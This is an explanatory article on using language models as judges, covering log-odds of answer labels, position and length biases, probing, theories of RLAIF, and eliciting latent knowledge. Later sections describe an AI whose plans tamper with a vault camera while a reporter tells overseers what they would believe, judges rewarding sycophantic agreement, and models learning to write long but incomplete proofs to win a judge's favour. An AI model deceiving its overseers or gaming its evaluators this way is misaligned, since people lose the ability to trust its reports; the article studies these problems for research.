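# Whether asking a language model which answer is better reveals its knowledge or its verbal habits

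## How a preference is read from answer probabilities

A large language model is a program that continues text. It computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Researchers also use these probabilities to measure which of two answers a model prefers. They put a question and two candidate answers, labeled "A" and "B", into the prompt, ask which answer is better, and compare the probabilities the model gives to the two labels. Researchers call a model used this way a judge.

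Language-model judges now do work that people used to do, such as labelling training data and comparing systems. How far to trust them depends on what the two probabilities reflect. They may reflect information the judge has about which answer is better, but they may also reflect habits of language from its training text, such as favouring the first answer or the longer one.

### From next-token probabilities to a score

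The prompt must end where an answer label, such as A or B, is the natural next token. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) presents a conversation, a sentence stating the standard of comparison, and two responses marked (A) and (B), then ends the prompt with "The answer is:". The model then computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Some probability usually goes to other tokens, so researchers rescale P(A) and P(B) to sum to one.

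For analysis it helps to go one step further and take the log-odds, where z stands for a logit:

log-odds of "A" = ln( P(A) / P(B) ) = z(A) − z(B)

Log-odds of 0 mean indifference, 1.39 corresponds to a probability of 0.80, and −1.39 to 0.20. The probabilities of other tokens do not affect the log-odds. Separate influences on the choice can be added together as log-odds but not as probabilities, because probabilities are bounded by 0 and 1.

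Reading the probability preserves information that the written letter loses, since 0.51 and 0.99 both come out as "A". *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) compared the single most probable judgment with the probability-weighted average of all the permitted judgments, and the average was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases. When the average was used, judges that answered immediately did better than judges that reasoned first in 30 of 40 cases. Bai and colleagues had earlier observed a likely cause, which is that the reasoning usually names the winner, so the label probability that follows is near 0 or 1 and no longer reflects how close the call was. Reasoning did improve the choices of their larger models, so they kept it and limited the resulting probabilities to between 40 and 60 percent before training on them.

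All this requires access to the probabilities, which some makers of closed models withhold. A thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, includes an error message stating that log-probabilities "are not supported with reasoning models". On Google's forum, the user J_Kvt reported in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* that the new models didn't return log-probabilities, while the older Gemini 2.5 Flash still did. With such models, researchers can only collect written verdicts, or ask the same question many times and count the answers. Detailed work on answer probabilities therefore relies mainly on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

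### What developers do with the scores

Researchers first read preferences from answer probabilities in order to train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, a second network called a reward model or preference model learns to predict their choices, and the language model then trains to produce responses that this network scores highly. Constitutional AI, a method from the company Anthropic, uses a model instead of people to make the comparisons about harm. First, a model criticises and rewrites its own harmful responses under written principles, the "constitution", and trains on the rewrites. The resulting model then produces pairs of responses to harmful prompts, and a feedback model compares each pair under one of 16 principles, drawn at random. The rescaled probabilities of (A) and (B) become the preference model's training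 targets, so a split of 0.7 to 0.3 is used without rounding. Bai and colleagues produced 182,831 comparisons this way and mixed them with 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness. They found that these soft targets worked much better than targets rounded to 0 or 1, and attributed this to the probabilities being fairly well calibrated, meaning that about 80% of verdicts given at 80% should be right.

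One of their principles was to choose the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely ...". This wording combines the question of which response is better with the question of what someone would be likely to say. A model could answer well by knowing what is harmless or by knowing how polite people sound.

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) is the general name for this kind of training, and Constitutional AI is one specific method within it. According to Interconnects' *Beyond human data*, the two terms blurred because a single paper introduced both. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) directly compared training on AI feedback with training on human feedback. Their judge, Google's PaLM 2 Large, read two responses and gave probabilities for the tokens "1" and "2", which were used to train a reward model. Human evaluators preferred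 the resulting summaries to those of a baseline without reinforcement learning 71% of the time, against 73% for training on human feedback, a difference small enough to be due to chance. A variant called direct RLAIF has no reward model. Instead, the judge rates each response from 1 to 10 during training, and the probability-weighted average rating, rescaled, serves as the reward. The judge's verdicts therefore reflect something that people like, but it is unclear what. Both kinds of training also lengthened the responses, and although both models still beat the baseline after a correction for length, that correction doesn't account for other habits of style.

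The practice has since spread. *MatrixReward* (2026) draws its training reward from a judge that returns "A", "B" or "TIE" for each item of a rubric. The prompt warns the judge not to infer quality from position, length or formatting alone. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (Guan and Du, 2026) uses judges to choose among finished answers. A model writes eight solutions to a problem, and these compete in a knockout tournament. Several judges vote on each match, each assessing one aspect, such as logical soundness. In *The Format is the Filter* (2026), Gondara, Novikova and colleagues used judges to filter 15,406 candidate training responses, trained models on the responses that were kept, and had four other judges evaluate those models. Systems like these mostly use the written verdict and ignore the probabilities behind it. But when a judge answers at once and always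 writes its most probable token, those probabilities determine the verdict, so anything that distorts them can change it.

### Asking twice, with the answers swapped

Suppose a judge sees answer X first, under the label A, and answer Y second, under B. It gives P(A) = 0.80. The researcher then swaps the answers, so Y is now first, under A, and the judge gives P(A) = 0.60. The judge picked A both times, so it picked X in the first order and Y in the second.

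The log-odds of "A" were 1.39 before the swap and 0.41 after it. Gondara and colleagues give the reasoning that untangles such a pair of readings. A preference for an answer follows the answer, so its sign flips when the answer moves. A preference for a slot stays put. Write q for the judge's preference for X over Y, and b for its lean towards "A":

X first: q + b = 1.39

Y first: −q + b = 0.41

Half the difference gives q = 0.49, which corresponds to a probability of 0.62 for X. Half the sum gives b = 0.90. This judge mildly prefers X, and its lean towards "A" is nearly twice as strong as that preference. Order averaging keeps q and discards b.

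Any two readings yield values for q and b, so a single pair cannot show that the model behind the arithmetic is right. One independent check is to show the judge the same answer in both slots. Any preference must then come from the slot. Gondara and colleagues tried both methods on three judges. When the order was swapped, two judges leaned towards slot B and the third leaned more strongly towards slot A. Given identical answers, the first two called a tie in more than 95% of cases, while the third did so in only 42.3% and on average favoured slot A. *BayesJudge* (2026) also finds that the lean varies by judge, from almost none to a strong one. In the swap above, "A" is always the first answer, so b combines any preference for the letter with any preference for the position.

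Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, state the decomposition for a whole collection of answers. For a given judge, each answer has a score s, and the log-odds that the judge prefers X to Y are s(X) − s(Y) + b when X comes first and s(X) − s(Y) − b when it comes second. Because the same b must fit every pair, the data can contradict the model. The model also makes it unnecessary to show every pair in both orders. If the judge sees X before Y, Y before Z, and Z before X, the log-odds of preferring the first answer in each comparison sum to 3b, because the scores cancel.

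The averaging has to be done on the log-odds. Lee and colleagues averaged the two preference distributions instead, which makes little difference in the worked example: X gets 0.80 and 0.40, so the mean is 0.60, where the log-odds give 0.62. The difference grows when the model leans strongly toward the first answer. If q stays at 0.49 and b rises to 3, X gets 0.97 in first place and 0.08 in second. The mean falls to 0.52, close to no preference, while the log-odds still give 0.62. Cai and colleagues avoid averaging probabilities for a related reason, which is that no single set of scores will generally reproduce the averages. Guan and Du use a cruder rule for their written verdicts, keeping a preference only if it survives the swap and otherwise choosing at random. In both examples, that rule would discard the entire preference of 0.49, because the favored answer changes with the order.

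Order averaging preserves the effect of any property that stays with an answer when its position changes. If X is the longer answer, it is longer in both positions, so any preference for length goes into q along with any judgment of quality. The 0.49 could be all quality, or 0.10 quality and 0.39 length. It could even be −0.20 quality and 0.69 length, in which case the judge prefers X overall despite a faint signal that Y is better.

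Order averaging can lower a judge's agreement with human labels even when it removes position bias as designed. Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) found this in *Opening LLM Judges*, using the adversarial part of the LLMBar benchmark, where the superficially better answer in each pair is the worse one. The raw verdicts of 50 judges agreed with the human labels 48.3% of the time, and order averaging reduced this to 45.6%, further below chance. The position bias had been partly masking a bias towards longer answers, and removing it exposed the length bias more fully.

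### Two hypotheses about q

Latent knowledge of quality is information inside the model that distinguishes better answers from worse ones, whether or not the model's verdict expresses it. On the hypothesis that models have this knowledge, the forced-choice question is a way to elicit it. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) holds that models straight from pretraining, the initial stage of pure text prediction, already have substantial competence, and that the difficulty lies in eliciting it reliably. It cites, among other evidence, that such models can match or beat versions with further training when given enough attempts at a task. This is weaker evidence of an ability to judge answers than it looks, because a model that produces one right answer in a hundred may still be unable to pick it out from the other ninety-nine.

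A linguistic prior is a tendency learned from text that moves the verdict for reasons other than quality. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) examined ten leading open-weight reward models and found that their values differed along several dimensions depending on the language model each started from. The difference between agency and communion (roughly, getting ahead and getting along) also appeared in an implicit reward computed from log-probabilities. Reward models differ from a judge answering "A" or "B" because they output a score and have been trained on preference data. But if a tendency from pretraining survives that much correction, there is little reason to assume that a judge with less preference training is free of such tendencies.

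Several kinds of prior matter here, and each needs its own test. The test must vary the prior's cue independently of answer quality, because in ordinary data the cue often favors the better answer, so knowledge and verbal habit would produce the same verdict.

| Prior | How to separate the cue from quality | If the verdict follows quality | If the verdict follows the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label and position | Swap the answers, rename the labels, or show one answer twice | X keeps the same log-odds wherever it stands; identical answers tie | The favoured letter or place keeps its advantage whatever stands there |
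| Length and style | Pair a short, plain, correct answer with a long or polished wrong one | The short answer wins | The polished answer wins, and accuracy drops below one half |
| Familiarity of the text | Reword the better answer in unusual language and keep its content | The log-odds barely move | The log-odds fall as the wording becomes less expected |
| Stock opinions about good answers | Choose questions where a usual virtue, such as caution or balance, is a fault | The blunt correct answer wins | The cautious answer wins |

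Length and position are surface features that a program can measure without understanding the answer. Measuring familiarity requires a language model. The usual measure is perplexity, which is low when the model gives high probability to the words in the answer. Stock opinions, such as that good answers admit uncertainty and kind ones reassure, are the hardest to isolate because most of them are usually true. When Bai and colleagues trained a model for too long against their preference model, it began adding phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its replies to hostile prompts. Reassurance was being rewarded for its own sake, but it is unclear from this episode whether the judge's verdicts or the later training caused this.

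A single verdict can reflect both knowledge and verbal habit. Suppose X is better but much shorter than the other answer. The judge's information about quality adds 0.6 to the log-odds for X, and its bias toward length subtracts 1.1. The total is −0.5, so the judge gives X a probability of 0.38 and chooses wrongly. Its knowledge still affected the result, since without it the probability would have been only 0.25. If the answers were equally long, the same judge would give X 0.65 and choose correctly. A wrong verdict can therefore mean that the judge lacked the information, that the information never reached the output, or that it did but was outweighed. On ordinary data, even a judge that only counts words can reach a right verdict.

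A prior can also be reasonable. If longer proofs are more often complete, a judge that cannot check a proof may do well to prefer the longer one. This is a kind of knowledge about answers in general, but it fails when someone relies on it to assess a particular answer. It fails worse once another model has trained against the judge and learned to write long but incomplete proofs.

### Looking behind the verdict

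A verdict reduces a long computation to one token. As a model processes a prompt, each layer produces long lists of numbers called activations, which anyone running an open-weight model can record. A probe is a small classifier, often little more than a weighted sum of activations, that predicts some property from them without changing the model. To look for knowledge of quality, a researcher runs the judge on labelled pairs, records the activations just before the verdict, fits the weights that best predict the labels, and tests them on pairs not used for fitting. Fitting the same probe to shuffled labels gives a baseline, since any success there is an artifact of the method.

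Mukherjee and Sitaram separate three claims that we conflate if we conclude that the judge "knew" which answer was better because the probe picked it where the verdict picked the worse one.

In the weakest sense, a judge model knows which answer is better if someone can predict the human label from its activations. Probes test for this, but a probe learns from labels that the judge never received, and it may combine pieces of information that the rest of the network doesn't use.

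Researchers test whether activations at some point in the network influence the verdict by editing them while the model runs and checking whether the output changes. A change shows that those activations matter, but not that the edit affected information about quality, because the same activations may also carry a preference for longer answers, and an edit can push the network into a state that no real prompt would produce.

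Mukherjee and Sitaram present evidence for decoding and for influence. They state that they have not shown the strongest claim, that the judge used the decoded information to reach its own verdict.

Someone who needs better labels can take them from a probe without knowing whether the judge would have used the same information. The question matters when someone is deciding whether to rely on the judge's own verdict, because information that plays no part in a verdict gives no reason to trust that verdict.

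### Human labels as a yardstick

In most of these tests, the "better" answer is the one a person chose. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) question whether such choices always express a preference. They cite survey research since the 1960s, which found that people readily answer questions on which they have no opinion, and often construct a preference on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. In PRISM, a dataset of human ratings of model responses, one annotator rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. When the same person rated two near-identical items, the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 136 of 683 pairs. In PluriHarms, where annotators rate how harmful a prompt is, the more consistent annotators gave harm ratings that were 13 points higher on average. Leaving out the least consistent annotators reversed the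 majority judgment on 18.6% of prompts.

These figures come from ratings of single items on a 100-point scale, and someone whose ratings vary by 15 points might still choose consistently between two answers shown side by side. The PluriHarms comparison uses seven pairs of similar prompts, and only three of those pairs matched in meaning. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that labels are sound when annotators share an understanding of the criterion, hold stable views and are asked a question that captures those views. They think clear differences in quality often meet these conditions. They leave open whether filtering out inconsistent annotators produces better reward models. The problems are concentrated in judgments of value, such as harm, tact or political balance.

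Random inconsistency in human labels makes a judge look worse than it is, but a consistent preference that the judge shares with the annotators, such as for long answers, makes it look better. Mukherjee and Sitaram report a probe that agreed with the human labels on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot comparisons, 75.6% of the time, while people agreed with one another 64.6% of the time. The probe may have detected answer quality despite the noise in the labels, or it may have learned what these annotators tend to like, and the agreement rate alone can't show which.

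What it means for a judge to know which answer is better also depends on what the labels are for. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes three roles annotators may have: extension, where they stand in for the designers' own judgment; evidence, where they provide evidence about some further fact; and authority, where they have the standing to decide the matter. A judge can be right where the labels are wrong if the labels are evidence. If they are authoritative, there is no further fact to know, and knowing which answer is better only means predicting what the people with that standing would choose.

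Some studies avoid the problem. Guan and Du score selections on competition mathematics, where the answer is known, and on chess positions, where an engine rates the move. These standards are firm but measure only a narrow kind of quality. Gondara and colleagues compare their judges with scores from GPT-4. They call the result agreement rather than accuracy, because they also used those scores to choose the reference answers with which they compared other responses.

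### Judging answers and preferring outcomes

A prompt almost identical to the one used for comparing answers can measure which states of the world a model prefers. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) described two outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property, and asked which the model would prefer, "A" or "B". They asked each question in both orders and pooled the answers, as a careful user of model judges would. From choices among 500 outcomes, they fitted a utility for each one, a number (with some spread) used to predict which outcome the model will choose. Larger models chose more coherently, and for the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle in which the model preferred X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X.

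Nothing outside the model makes such a choice correct, so coherence is the natural thing to measure. When a judge compares two answers to a question, its choice can usually be right or wrong, and coherence is much less informative about which it is. A judge that always picks the longer answer is perfectly coherent, because its choices contain no cycles and fit a single scale, word count, even when the longer answer is worse.

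## Theories of why a model might judge better than it writes

Training a model on its own verdicts adds no outside information about which answers are good. Young (2026), in *Why Does RLAIF Work At All?*, asks why this should help. If the model could already identify the better answer, why didn't it write that answer? And if it couldn't, what can training on its verdict add? Under the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, processing a signal cannot add information about its source, so the verdicts can only rearrange what the model already holds.

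A model may judge better than it writes because it holds information that it doesn't use when writing. Theories differ over what keeps the model from using this information, and over whether the information is about quality or only about what people tend to say about quality.

### The latent value hypothesis

Young proposes that models pick up human values from pretraining text, which includes ethical debate and arguments about harm, but make little use of them when writing. A prompt that asks which response is less harmful brings them out. To make this exact, Young represents each response X as a vector h(X), a list of numbers taken from the model's activations, and assumes that everything depends on three directions in the same space:

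Writing: ln P(X) = h(X)·w + a constant for the prompt

Judging: log-odds of X over Y = (h(X) − h(Y))·v_c

True quality: S(X) = h(X)·v* + noise

The dot product h(X)·w multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds the results, so it is large when h(X) points the same way as w. The direction w governs what the model tends to write. The judging prompt activates v_c, and v* is the direction of true quality, which means safety in Young's paper. The noise term covers whatever h(X) leaves out.

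The judging formula has no term for a lean towards a label or position, so it describes q, the preference that remains after averaging over answer order. Anything else that affects the verdict, including length and tone, has to enter through v_c.

Young then analyses training the model on these verdicts by direct preference optimization, which raises the probability of the preferred response in each pair relative to the other and penalises departures from the original model. The trained model writes along w + λv_c instead of w, where λ is larger when the penalty is weaker. For small λ, average safety changes by about λ(Σv_c)·v*, where Σ describes how the vectors of the model's own responses vary. If they vary equally in every direction, training improves average safety exactly when v_c·v* is positive, so the prompt's direction needs to point only slightly towards safety.

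Young illustrates this in two dimensions with v* = (1, 0), so the first coordinate is safety. The writing direction, w = (0.1, 0.995), has only a small safety component, while the judging direction, v_c = (0.95, 0.31), is close to v*. With λ = 1, the new writing direction is (1.05, 1.305), or (0.63, 0.78) when rescaled to length 1, so its safety component rises from 0.10 to 0.63.

For example, a response X at (1, 0) is safer than a response Y at (0, 1), but Y has more of whatever else the model tends to write. Before training, the model is 0.41 times as likely to write X as Y, but when asked to judge, it favours X with log-odds of 0.95 − 0.31 = 0.64, a probability of 0.65. After training, it is 0.77 times as likely to write X as Y.

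The same arithmetic can make a model worse. Young supposes a prompt that activates (−0.8, 0.6). Training on the resulting judgments gives a writing direction of (−0.7, 1.595), or (−0.40, 0.92) after rescaling, which leans away from safety. In the pair above, this judge prefers X with probability 0.20, and the trained model is a tenth as likely to write X as Y. Young's proof that such prompts exist assumes that some wording can activate an antisocial direction, which is plausible given what is on the internet. Young suggests that wording that doesn't look malicious, such as a request for "authenticity" or for not being preachy, might be enough.

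Even the best prompt can use only what the vectors encode. Young measures this limit with ρ, the correlation between true safety and the part of it that h(X) captures. If someone with perfect information picks the safer of two random responses, the pick is on average 0.56 standard deviations safer than a random response. Using only the encoded part multiplies that gain by ρ, so at ρ = 0.8 it is 0.45. Young derives this ceiling for a choice between two responses and extends it to trained models by appeal to "standard arguments". In an appendix, he adds a separate limit, which is that even if the vectors encode all the information, there may be no prompt wording that can extract it.

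### How much the hypothesis assumes

Young gives two reasons why v_c should lie closer to v* than w does. Only a small fraction η of pretraining text concerns values, so he takes w·v* to be about η. The designers wrote the judging prompt to ask about values directly, so he takes v_c·v* to be about 1. The difference is about 1 − η, or 0.99 if one percent of the text concerns values.

Young's subtraction is correct, but his premises already assume the gap. He assumes that a prompt about quality activates a direction close to true quality, but someone relying on a judge needs to find out whether it does. He leaves the mechanism by which prompts select directions outside the paper's scope, and acknowledges that his framework cannot predict from a prompt's text which direction it will activate.

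The formalism therefore fits a less flattering explanation equally well, in which the prompt activates "text of the kind people approve". Approved text is usually safer than average, so this direction also has a positive product with v*. Training on the verdicts still helps, and the judge can still look better than the writer. If the second coordinate in the same example represents a reassuring tone, the judge (0.95, 0.31) gives positive weight to both safety and reassurance. When X is safer by 0.2 and Y is more reassuring by 1, the log-odds for X are 0.19 − 0.31 = −0.12, and the judge picks the less safe response.

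Young concedes in his discussion of related work that there is "no guarantee that the elicited direction reflects true values rather than a proxy".

The evidence he gathers doesn't settle it either. He ran no new experiments. He cites a finding by Arditi and colleagues (2024) that a single direction controls refusal in 13 chat models and exists before any safety training. Like other results from probes, this supports the claim that pretraining encodes something about harm, but it doesn't establish that a judging prompt uses it. He also cites Lee and colleagues' finding that larger models give better preference labels, since larger models should encode values better. But larger models should also be better at predicting what people approve of, which could explain the same result.

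Young shows in an appendix that the linear account cannot represent qualities that are good in moderation, such as assertiveness, formality and level of detail. No fixed direction means "better" for these qualities, because adding more helps a response that has too little and harms one that has too much. A judge's verbal habits are also likely to matter for them. A judge that always favors more detail would fit the judging formula perfectly and still be wrong about every answer that already has enough.

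### When checking is easier than writing

Young intends his hypothesis for values. For tasks with a correct answer, he points to a different theory, "sharpening", which Huang, Block and colleagues set out in *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024). In this theory the obstacle is search, because a model that writes one token at a time may miss an answer that it would score highly if shown it.

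Suppose a model gives probability 0.6 to one opening word, which leads to ten equally likely answers, and 0.4 to another, which leads to a single answer nine times in ten. If it always picks the more likely word, its answer has probability 0.06. The answer it missed has probability 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. Finding the most probable answer is intractable in the worst case, but computing the probability of a given answer is easy. Once the model has found high-probability answers by sampling, it can train on them and then produce them directly.

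Huang and colleagues prove that the number of samples this takes has to grow with the average of 1/p, where p is the probability that the original model writes its own most probable answer. Their theorems cover only reaching that answer, and they state as an assumption that it is also a good one.

Their experiments give the assumption some support. They drew up to 50 answers to each question from several models, mostly on mathematics, science and logic, and kept the one with the highest string probability. This beat ordinary random sampling for every pairing of model and task. It often, though not always, beat greedy decoding, which takes the most likely token at each step. Training one small model, Phi3.5-Mini, on answers selected this way raised its accuracy by 19% over greedy decoding on the MATH benchmark, but by only 2% on the easier GSM8k. In some cases, drawing more samples made the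 results worse. Either the model was too weak for its probabilities to be informative, or the method favoured short answers, which tend to have higher probabilities because they contain fewer tokens, but leave out useful reasoning.

Huang and colleagues score answers by string probability. They note that a prompted verdict could be used instead, but they didn't test one. In Young's notation, scoring by string probability means setting v_c equal to w. Training then strengthens the model's existing tendencies in what it writes. In the two-dimensional example, average safety still rises because w·v* is positive (0.1), but only about a tenth as much as with Young's judging prompt. So improvement after training on verdicts doesn't show that the judge had access to information that the writer had left unused.

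In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) show more cleanly that a model can recognise what it can't produce. They trained a model with a billion parameters to tell Hamiltonian cycles, routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start, from routes that don't. They scored each route by how much training had changed its probability. On new networks the model ranked 99.3% of pairs correctly but generated no correct cycles. This is possible because the score depends on relative change. A correct route's probability can rise twentyfold, from one in a billion to one in 50 million, which is enough for a clear margin over incorrect routes but leaves the route very unlikely to be generated. This resolves the first half of Young's puzzle, at least for this task. But the model learned from labelled pairs, so the result is little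 evidence of whether a prompt alone would draw out such an ability.

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) uses the same asymmetry to explain why training on fresh responses, scored by a learned reward model, beats training directly on a fixed set of comparisons, even though the first method has no extra information. If the rule for checking is simpler than the rule for writing, a model can learn to check from fewer examples than it needs to learn to write.

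It is unclear how general the asymmetry is. Recalling a fact involves little search, so checking a fact should be no easier than stating it. One earlier comparison found no gap on factual questions. *The Future of Facts* (2026) reports a robust gap in controlled experiments with invented facts, but only within a certain range of exposure to the data. It also cites work on other tasks where models generate better than they check.

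### A reward already in the logits

*Generalist Reward Models* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) makes the boldest claim for latent knowledge, that any model trained on next-token prediction already contains a general reward function. The argument starts from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers someone's goals from their behavior. One version looks for the scores that make a set of demonstrations most probable. Next-token training does exactly this with the model's logits, treating human text as the demonstrations. The logits therefore solve the inverse reinforcement learning problem, and a standard formula turns them into a reward for each token.

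Adding up the rewards over a whole answer, most terms cancel:

reward(answer) = α ln P(answer given prompt) + a constant for the prompt

Here α is a fixed scale. The constant also cancels when two answers respond to the same prompt, so the answer with the higher reward is the one with the higher string probability.

Li and colleagues connect this reward with true quality by assuming that the people who wrote the training text acted optimally for the true reward, apart from some randomness. Then the preference probabilities computed from the logits differ from the true ones by at most αHε/2, where H is the length of the answer in tokens and ε is the largest gap, over all tokens and contexts, between the model's log-probabilities and the writers'. With α = 1, an answer of 200 tokens and ε = 0.01, this limit is 1, which is already the most that two probabilities can differ. In a second theorem,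 the upper limit on the shortfall of a model trained on this reward grows with H, while the limit for the original model grows with H². Comparing these upper limits doesn't prove that the trained model is better in any particular case.

The argument depends mostly on the assumption that people write text in proportion to its quality. Under that assumption, whatever people write more often is better by definition, so a popular misconception outranks a correction that few people make. Li and colleagues themselves warn that a model trained this way might reward itself for false or harmful text that fits its learned patterns.

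They also apply the result to prompted verdicts by treating the question, the answer and "Is the answer correct?" as one long prompt, and "Yes" as a one-token response. The probability of "Yes" then measures the reward of writing "Yes" at that point. With H = 1 the limit on the error is much tighter, but it guarantees only that the verdict matches what the writers of such text would have put there. The verdict is therefore informative about quality if those writers are good judges, but it will also have any bias they share.

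In their experiments, Li and colleagues changed the theorem's score by giving later tokens less weight. On RM-Bench, a test of reward models, each token counted 7% less than the one before, until the weight reached a floor of 3% of the first token's after about fifty tokens. With this weighting, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct chose the better answer 70.2% of the time, against 64.6% when the same model answered yes or no about each response. On the comparisons that the benchmark classes as hard, the yes-or-no verdict did better, at 57.8% against 49.4% for the weighted score.

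Razin and colleagues trained two kinds of reward model on the same preference data. One kind took the reward from the probability of the response, and the other took it from the model's internal representation of the response. The models that used the response's probability relied more on particular words and did worse when responses were paraphrased or translated, although they did as well or better when the subject changed to mathematics or code. A variant that used the probability of the answer "Yes" behaved like the models that used the internal representation. This suggests that a verdict can draw on something other than the answer's wording, though the result may not carry over to a judge that hasn't been trained on preferences.

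### What the model knows and what a person would conclude

A model's verdict may merely predict human opinion, a problem with a close parallel in older work on AI oversight. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. It predicts what the camera will show after each plan, and its owners choose plans whose predicted video looks good. Some plans swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. The system must represent the tampering in some form to predict the video correctly, so the owners train a "reporter", an added part that answers questions about what is happening.

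The reporter can be trained only on cases where people are confident of the answer. Two different kinds of reporter would do well on those cases. A direct translator translates the system's own picture of events into human terms. A human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the video and reports that. When people can see what happened, their belief is correct, so both reporters give the same answers and have the same training error. Their answers diverge when a plan is too clever for people to follow. If the diamond is gone but the camera still shows one, the translator reports that it's gone and the simulator reports that it's safe.

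The vault example also works with two proofs, one sound and one flawed. If a careful reader can find the flaw, a judge that reports what it knows and a judge that predicts the reader's opinion will both choose the sound proof. If the flaw is too subtle for the reader, only the first judge will. More examples that readers can check therefore will not distinguish the two judges.

Training would favour a simulator over a translator if the labels contain mistakes. If the reader is wrong about 5% of the training pairs, a perfect translator scores 95% because its answers don't match the wrong labels, while a perfect simulator scores 100% because it reproduces the errors.

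A model doesn't necessarily learn to copy the errors. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) discuss evidence that strong models trained on a weaker model's labels correct some of its mistakes, possibly because the intended rule is simpler than the rule plus a list of exceptions. They expect this to fail when the mistakes follow a simple pattern of their own, such as rewarding agreement with the user. By that reasoning, a model would probably also copy a preference for longer answers, which is a very simple pattern.

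Looking inside a model is of limited help in telling whether its judgments reflect its knowledge. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a proposal to reward reporters whose answers change when the system's internal state changes, since a simulator could ignore most of that state. The counterexample is a simulator that uses the state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations consistent with the video. Its answers would depend on the internal state without reporting it. *Two challenges for ELK* raises another difficulty, which is distinguishing a model's beliefs from its other representations. A model judging proofs may well represent both which proof is sound and which one a reader would prefer.

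### Observations that would separate the theories

If search is the obstacle, the advantage of judging over writing should shrink when there is little to search through. A researcher could test this by measuring the advantage on long proofs and on questions with one-word answers, holding the model and subject fixed. If the advantage persisted for one-word answers, that would favour Young's account, in which the judging prompt activates information that the model leaves unused in ordinary writing.

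Repeated training would also help distinguish the theories. Li and colleagues prove that extracting a new reward from the trained model and training on it again changes nothing, because the model is already optimal for that reward. Young expects further rounds to keep helping, up to the ceiling, as long as the judging prompt still activates the same direction. Continued gains would therefore count against the idea that verdicts contain only the reward in the text probabilities, but they wouldn't show that v_c is close to true quality, since a direction for approval could also produce gains.

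To test whether a model judges quality or predicts approval, researchers need pairs of answers that people consistently judge wrongly, with the correct answer known by other means, such as a machine-checked proof. They also need evidence that the model has the relevant knowledge, for instance that it gets the deciding step right when asked about that step alone. A model that reports what it knows should then choose the correct answer, while one that predicts opinion should choose the answer people prefer.

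The wording of the question can then vary while the pairs stay the same. If "Which answer is correct?" and "Which answer would most readers think is correct?" produce the same log-odds even where readers are known to be wrong, the judge is probably treating them as one question. Harris and colleagues found that describing the evaluator can substantially change a model's judgments. They trained a model to say whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition was right, and often rewarded it for agreeing with the user. When the training prompts stated how suggestible the evaluator was, and the test prompt described a strict one, the model approved 21.6% of wrong answers, compared with 47.9% for models trained without the description. Three of the nine runs stayed sycophantic despite the description.

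Even if the two wordings produced different judgments, a model asked for the correct answer might be predicting what an expert would say rather than using its own knowledge. Distinguishing the two requires pairs of answers that experts also judge wrongly.

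## Experiments that change the order, labels and format of the question

If a model's choice between two answers depends only on their quality, it should stay the same when anything else changes. Researchers can test this without knowing which answer is better. They keep both answers word for word, change their order, their labels or the wording of the question, and check whether the model still picks the same answer.

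A verdict can also change by chance, because many hosted models respond differently when they receive the same prompt twice. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, therefore sent each original prompt twice and subtracted the rate of changes on repetition from the rate after a swap to measure bias. If 9% of verdicts change after a swap and 4% change on repetition, the bias is 5 percentage points. The correction can be large. Ok, Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, put multiple-choice questions to three closed models. OpenAI's gpt-5.6-terra changed its answer to 6.7% of the questions when the options changed order, and to 6.2% when the order stayed the same. For gpt-6-luna the figures were 21.0% and 16.8%, and it was the only one of the three models for which reordering clearly caused more changes than repetition did.

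### Separating the letter from the place

To split the lean b into a liking for the letter and a liking for the place, a researcher has to vary the letters and the order independently, which takes four prompts. With q again as the judge's preference for answer X, write f for its lean towards whichever answer comes first, and a for its lean towards the letter A. If these simply add up, the log-odds for X are:

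X first, labelled A: q + f + a

X first, labelled B: q + f − a

X second, labelled A: q − f + a

X second, labelled B: q − f − a

The average of all four is q, and the differences between them give f and a.

Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas (2026), in *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users*, used this design with gpt-6-luna as the judge. The model played a student with particular tastes and chose between two tutors' answers, with its reasoning turned off. They sampled four written choices per prompt and converted the counts into log-odds. Across five groups of simulated students, the lean towards "A" was 0.13 to 0.23, which would move an even verdict to a probability between 0.53 and 0.56. The lean towards the first answer was larger, at 0.24 to 0.48. An ordinary swap would have shown only the sum of the two, between 0.46 and 0.61, and a reader could easily have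 attributed all of it to the letter.

The judge's log-odds before and after a swap correlated at 0.89 to 0.90 when the labels changed places, but at only 0.65 to 0.72 when the answers did. A constant preference for one position would hardly lower the correlation, because it would shift every pair by the same amount. The effect of order must therefore differ from pair to pair, and averaging over the two orders cancels only the constant part. All four prompts favoured the same answer in just 54% to 55% of comparisons.

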